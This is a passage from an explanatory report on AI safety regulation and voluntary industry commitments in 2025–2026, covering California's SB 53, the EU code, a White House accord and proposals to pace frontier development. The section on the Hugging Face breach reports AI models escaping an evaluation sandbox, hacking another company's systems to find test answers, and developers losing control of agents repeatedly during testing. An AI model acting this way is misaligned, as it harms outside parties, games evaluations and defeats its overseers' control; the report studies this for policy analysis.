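Large developers may obey for other reasons. A proven breach would worry investors and business customers, and help people suing the company over something else. In Europe, a developer could also be punished with loss of access to the market, which could cost it far more than a fine of 3 per cent of turnover.

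Late changes to California's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments for internal models confidential, according to California Legislature records. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that would have required developers to hire outside auditors from 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

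### When companies write their own rules

SB 53 makes a developer follow its own framework but doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a company can set its danger thresholds so high that it never has to stop. The same is true under the Seoul commitments.

A law that holds developers to their own promises could reward modest ones. Suppose a strong promise costs 10 to keep and brings the developer 6 in goodwill, while a modest one costs 3 and brings 2. A developer that breaks its promise saves the cost, and keeps the goodwill if it hides the breach for long enough. If a law then requires developers to make a promise and adds an expected penalty of 12 for breaking it, the developer does best by making a modest promise and keeping it, because it loses 1 instead of the 4 it would lose by keeping a strong one.

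| Developer's choice | Result without the law | Result with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Strong promise, kept | −4 | −4 |
| Strong promise, broken | 6 | −6 |
| Modest promise, kept | −1 | −1 |
| Modest promise, broken | 2 | −10 |
| No promise | 0 | Illegal |

The law leads a developer that cares only about its own profit to make the modest promise and keep it, rather than make the strong promise and break it. The developer's published policy looks worse as a result, but the public is better off because some safety work is better than none.

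However, the law could do harm if a developer that would have kept the strong promise anyway now promises less to avoid breaking the rule by accident. A maximum penalty of $1 million limits that danger because sincere developers have little to fear from it, but it also does little to stop developers that don't intend to keep their promises.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. This separation lets a company keep its strongest promises out of the document the state can enforce. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 didn't prevent this. Even if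 the promise had been in the compliance document, the law would have let Anthropic drop it as long as it published a justification.

Companies may have a more innocent reason for keeping two documents, since a voluntary policy can include research goals and rough plans that wouldn't make sense as legal duties. OpenAI's compliance document is also stricter than its voluntary framework in one respect, because its rule against deploying models with unacceptable risk has no exception for when rivals are careless. The documents are therefore consistent with companies promising less under legal pressure, but they don't establish it.

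SB 53 also covers what developers say in their voluntary policies. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Finding out whether a company has kept its word is harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI laws, but the text of SB 53 supports this criticism. The law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside testers, but not to let them check whether it followed its framework.

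*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's approach as a way to gather evidence before governments write stricter rules. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials some power to check them. Readers have reason to be careful with this argument, though not to reject it, because one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

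### The breach that California's law missed

The first big test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, then searched for the evaluation's answers in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to the evaluation.

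SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Under the law, stolen model weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A catastrophe also counts, but only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm.

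The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and KQED concludes that this exception covers the test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would escape, so a prosecutor could argue that the exception doesn't apply. The state would still have to prove the deception and the higher risk.

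OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. We don't know how many other companies had similar incidents and kept quiet. A company's rivals benefit from its report but don't share the bad publicity, so a voluntary system is likely to produce too few reports.

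The European code is better suited to this kind of incident. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required at the model's risk rating. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can protect itself this way by wording them ambiguously. No penalty is known to have followed.

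California acted more forcefully after the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes. But a court can use the older laws to order a company to stop, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for.

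The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, a subpoena produced information that the reporting rules had not. The complaint also describes an externality when it argues that other organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

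OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The allegations remain unproven. If the state wins, companies will learn that ordinary law can punish them for breaking voluntary safety promises, at least when they used those promises to reassure the public.

The European Commission has moved more slowly. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

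The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about how far the act reaches. The Commission could argue that each company failed to assess the risks of its internal research properly. OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The exemption may fit Sol less well, because it is harder to call a model already on the market a research project. If the exemption covers both, Europe's large fines will not deter careless testing before release.

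California began to fill gaps in its AI rules in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditing, summarised in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by January 2029. Newsom then ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

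The resulting recommendations would change SB 53's basic approach. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set minimum safety standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development. Under these proposals, which are not yet law, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

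### Pressure without a statute

The federal government has used a different kind of pressure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

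This pressure was far stronger than anything in SB 53. A developer earning $500 million a year from the models it had to withdraw would lose $26 million in sales over 19 days off the market, 26 times California's maximum penalty. A developer that has seen this happen to a rival has good reason to give the government early access, even though the framework is officially voluntary.

It is a poor substitute for a mandate, however. A law has published conditions that apply to every company it covers, so each developer knows what its rivals must do. The administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November. Developers can't tell which safeguards would satisfy it or whether it will treat their rivals the same way, so a careful developer gains little protection from careless competitors. An official can also use this power for reasons unrelated to safety,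 such as rewarding a political ally.

### The case against mandates

Critics worry most about small companies. If complying with a safety law cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.01 per cent from one that earns $50 billion. The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare start-ups the heaviest duties, but a company just above the threshold still pays a larger share of its revenue than the market leaders do.

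Established companies may even welcome this. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, as well as stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that such rules could become a "moat" around established developers, though he also thought they might be necessary.

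OpenAI also had a competitive reason to change its mind. It had already paid for expensive new safeguards and accepted delays to its research, while rivals that hadn't could move faster. A mandate would remove that disadvantage, much as equal rules under the ozone treaty suited DuPont. Since a sincere developer and one trying to block competitors would both support the law, OpenAI's support is weak evidence of its motives. Legislators can learn more from the law's details, such as whether the new duties would apply only to companies big enough to afford them.

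Rules can also age quickly. SB 53's reporting definitions were less than seven months old when the Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in them. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated too if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to pass them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policies, but waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

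Letting companies write their own frameworks partly solves this problem, because they can revise a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. But it also lets them decide how safe to be. New York's approach of letting an agency make the rules might avoid both problems, if the agency can hire people who understand the technology.

Different laws in different places add to the cost. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly because they would add to this fragmentation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. But opponents blocked a federal bill in September 2026, so there is still no national safety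 law to replace the state laws.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills are converging on a duty to adopt and publish a safety framework. A developer can often satisfy several laws by following the strictest one, for example by reporting every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. This is harder when the laws define "incident" differently.

Finally, strict laws could push AI development elsewhere. To escape them, a company would have to give up the market as well as move its offices, because the EU's rules apply to any model sold there and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Meta did this on a small scale in 2024, when it withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Few developers would abandon California or New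 York to avoid a fine of $1 million, but California's proposed powers to shut down models and limit research would give them a stronger reason to move their riskiest work.

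## The 2026 promises to slow down and submit to audits

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers argued publicly that AI development should slow down. No law required them to slow down, and competition law might stop them from agreeing to do so together.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models. Developers would join voluntarily at first. Like INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, it would let rivals share the work of checking one another. Such a body could survive some free riding on its costs. If five developers share the cost equally and one leaves, each of the others pays 25 per cent instead of 20. They could lose much more if the developer that left skips the tests and releases its models sooner, and a voluntary body can't prevent that.

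On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many evidently did not expect their employers to slow down without outside help.

### Rivals who agreed to slow down

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing down. Its first step, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to each frontier developer, including offices, badges and company laptops. Next, democratic governments would work with the industry on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States would seek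 agreements with China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both companies, also agreed that development needed to slow down. Altman added that progress would still be rapid and that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs".

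If these leaders meant what they said, they faced an assurance problem, since each would slow down if sure the others would too. But making the statements required no sacrifice, and a developer that hoped to free ride would have made them too.

Embedded evaluators could help tell the two apart, because they could see the training runs and internal models that a developer hides from its rivals. However, rivals would gain confidence only if the evaluators could report what they saw and the company could not choose lenient ones. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, such audits will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

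### Four layers of checks

On 29 September six companies signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

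1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
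4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit the pace of AI development, although several signatories had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier.

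The outside audit could still be a real change, because no leading developer was known to have hired outsiders to check its safety tests. Its value depends largely on what the auditors examine. The chemical industry's auditors checked management systems, not pollution. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a company's controls work as designed without assessing whether the design is good enough.

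On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. The board committee matters because a team that finds a problem achieves little if the people it reports to can ignore it. A committee of independent directors might have overruled the executives if it had learned of the warnings and been willing to delay a product.

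Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that deceive their customers.

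A signatory that breaks its promises may still face legal trouble, because a state could use the accord against it, as California is doing with OpenAI's earlier public statements.

There is little public evidence so far that the signatories have complied. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but the company had promised to do this before it signed. No company is known to have published an outside audit of its controls under the accord.

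The government could ask for such evidence itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Neither body is known to have checked whether the companies are keeping their promises.

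### The bill one senator stopped

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. The bill would have made safety reviews compulsory. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

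One objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill, and members of both parties were interested. John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried the same procedure earlier that month with an "AI Emergency Button Act", which also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But those talks had stalled by the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

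The House of Representatives was no closer to passing a law. Speaker Mike Johnson stood beside Trump and the executives and offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trump opposed legislation.

In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms concede little when the threat of legislation is weak. An accord on audits that sets no penalty and no limit on the speed of development is roughly what the model would predict.

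The accord may also have further weakened the threat of legislation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and officials who believe this have less reason to support a law. But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law, and Congress could then start from standards the companies had already endorsed. On 19 November, three House members from both parties published an outline for a broad safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

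### When it is illegal to agree to slow down

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements among rivals to limit output, whatever their purpose. Safety is a poor defence for such agreements. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided that competition was in the public interest.

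The danger for AI developers depends on what they do together. The table is a rough guide.

| What a developer does | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Delays its own model without consulting rivals | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Warns rivals of a flaw or shares a safety test | Low, if they don't discuss prices or release plans |
| Agrees with rivals on a safety standard | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out competitors |
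| Agrees with rivals on when to train or release models | High |
| Joins rivals in lobbying for a law that would slow everyone down | Low, because courts protect lobbying |

Developers may therefore jointly ask Congress for a slowdown they could not safely arrange themselves. The president's approval doesn't solve this problem, because only Congress can change the law.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The companies could respond that people can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. But the suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed discussions that a coordinated slowdown would need.

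Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption to work on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast the technology should advance, and argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so it has its own reasons to fear such an arrangement, but the largest companies could still choose rules that suit them.

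In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might reassure companies that want to exchange warnings or tests, as it did in 2014 for companies exchanging information about cyber threats. It would help less with an agreed slowdown, because customers could still sue, as the subscribers did, even if regulators promised not to.

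A mandate avoids the difficulty because developers don't have to agree on anything with their rivals if a law requires all of them to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. The government would then choose the limit, which an exemption would leave to developers.

### What Anthropic could do alone

Anthropic could slow down without anyone's permission, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make its AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

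In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how long each such measure would postpone particular milestones. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that made the estimates with a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. The model's results vary widely, so the group reported medians.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
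|---|---|---|
| One training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| A 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

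A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only three days because its research continues. Its staff keep looking for better training methods, and the run can use whatever they have found by the time it starts in January. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. As a simplified illustration (not the forecasters' own calculation), suppose the new model would make research 6 per cent faster. Getting it 42 days late would then lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress.

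A two-week wait does more because it applies to every new model, and each one would otherwise speed up work on the next. Lifland assumes that Anthropic keeps the wait in place throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. The estimates for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

The 2–3 day estimate is approximate, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also measures only postponement. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security, the benefit could be worth far more than a three-day delay.

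Anthropic's measures cost it money, since it can't earn anything from a model it hasn't released. But they may also help it raise money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". A reputation for caution might reassure some of those investors. Amodei describes the measures as steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", so for now it can end them when it likes.

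Amodei argues that one company's example can change the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Safety work that mostly benefits others would then also help a developer attract staff, giving it less reason to free ride.

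OpenAI's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators fits this account. But Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who favours stronger limits, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race for more powerful AI. Candidates may also praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method works best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, and a six-week delay is harder for rivals to copy than embedding evaluators.

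### A speed limit by law or by agreement

In the same essay, Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

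The most novel principle limits how quickly developers can use AI to build better AI. Developers have long used models for routine help, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human involvement, and that successor might build the next. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend it.

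Every company would lose the same 60 to 90 days, so none would fall behind by obeying. But a developer that cheated would gain a large advantage, and outsiders would struggle to tell which model had helped with a piece of research. The embedded evaluators would therefore have to enforce the waiting period as well as assess the risks.

Lifland supports the evaluators, the testing and the waiting period, but doubts that regulators should rely on blocking models whose safeguards fall short. Tests of risk are still too crude to settle disputes over whether safeguards are adequate. Lifland would also limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, a quantity easier to measure than risk.

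The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed on 30 November that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

They suggest measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and a better model scores lower. A number like this is much clearer than the thresholds in most safety frameworks, so rivals could more easily see when someone had broken the agreement.

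But a clear limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is useful only if it tracks the danger. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Developers could stay within the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and would make it more capable without improving its text prediction. OpenAI's plan also carries more legal risk than Amodei's, because rivals would be limiting competition by agreeing to cap their products' abilities rather than obeying a law.

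### Does regulation protect the leaders?

According to Axios, Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because frequent audits and resident evaluators would cost a small developer a larger share of its income, and companies such as Anthropic would probably help define the standards.

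Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The waiting period would hold back the leaders most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by showing they obeyed the regulations. A company that wanted protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. But Anthropic would benefit from the export controls Amodei supports, which make it harder for Chinese rivals to get advanced chips.

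Supporters of the White House accord think it can do some of this work without new law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Amodei sees legislation as the next step, whereas Basu reports that Sacks treated the accord as "mission accomplished". The accord doesn't settle whether legislation should follow, which is why six companies can all sign it.

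### Slowing down without losing to China

An American law would bind every developer in the United States but not developers in China. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, especially if it keeps restricting chip sales to China.

Lifland doubts that this would be enough and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, and even the 60–90-day wait could use up much of it. If the lead were eight months and the wait delayed the most capable systems by three and a half to five months, about half the lead would be gone unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might slow down somewhat, since they learn from American models, but probably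 not by as much.

The two men therefore recommend different first moves. Amodei would slow American development while negotiating with China, but keep the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The choice depends largely on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, which nobody can yet measure.

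In the September plan, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder, followed by a limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown would be hardest. Amodei compared the limit on self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the cooperation a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

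Barrett's theory gives more reason for hope about agreements between just two countries, but only if each can see what the other is doing. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government would choose what to report, however, so a joint slowdown would also need inspectors who could find what a government had left out.
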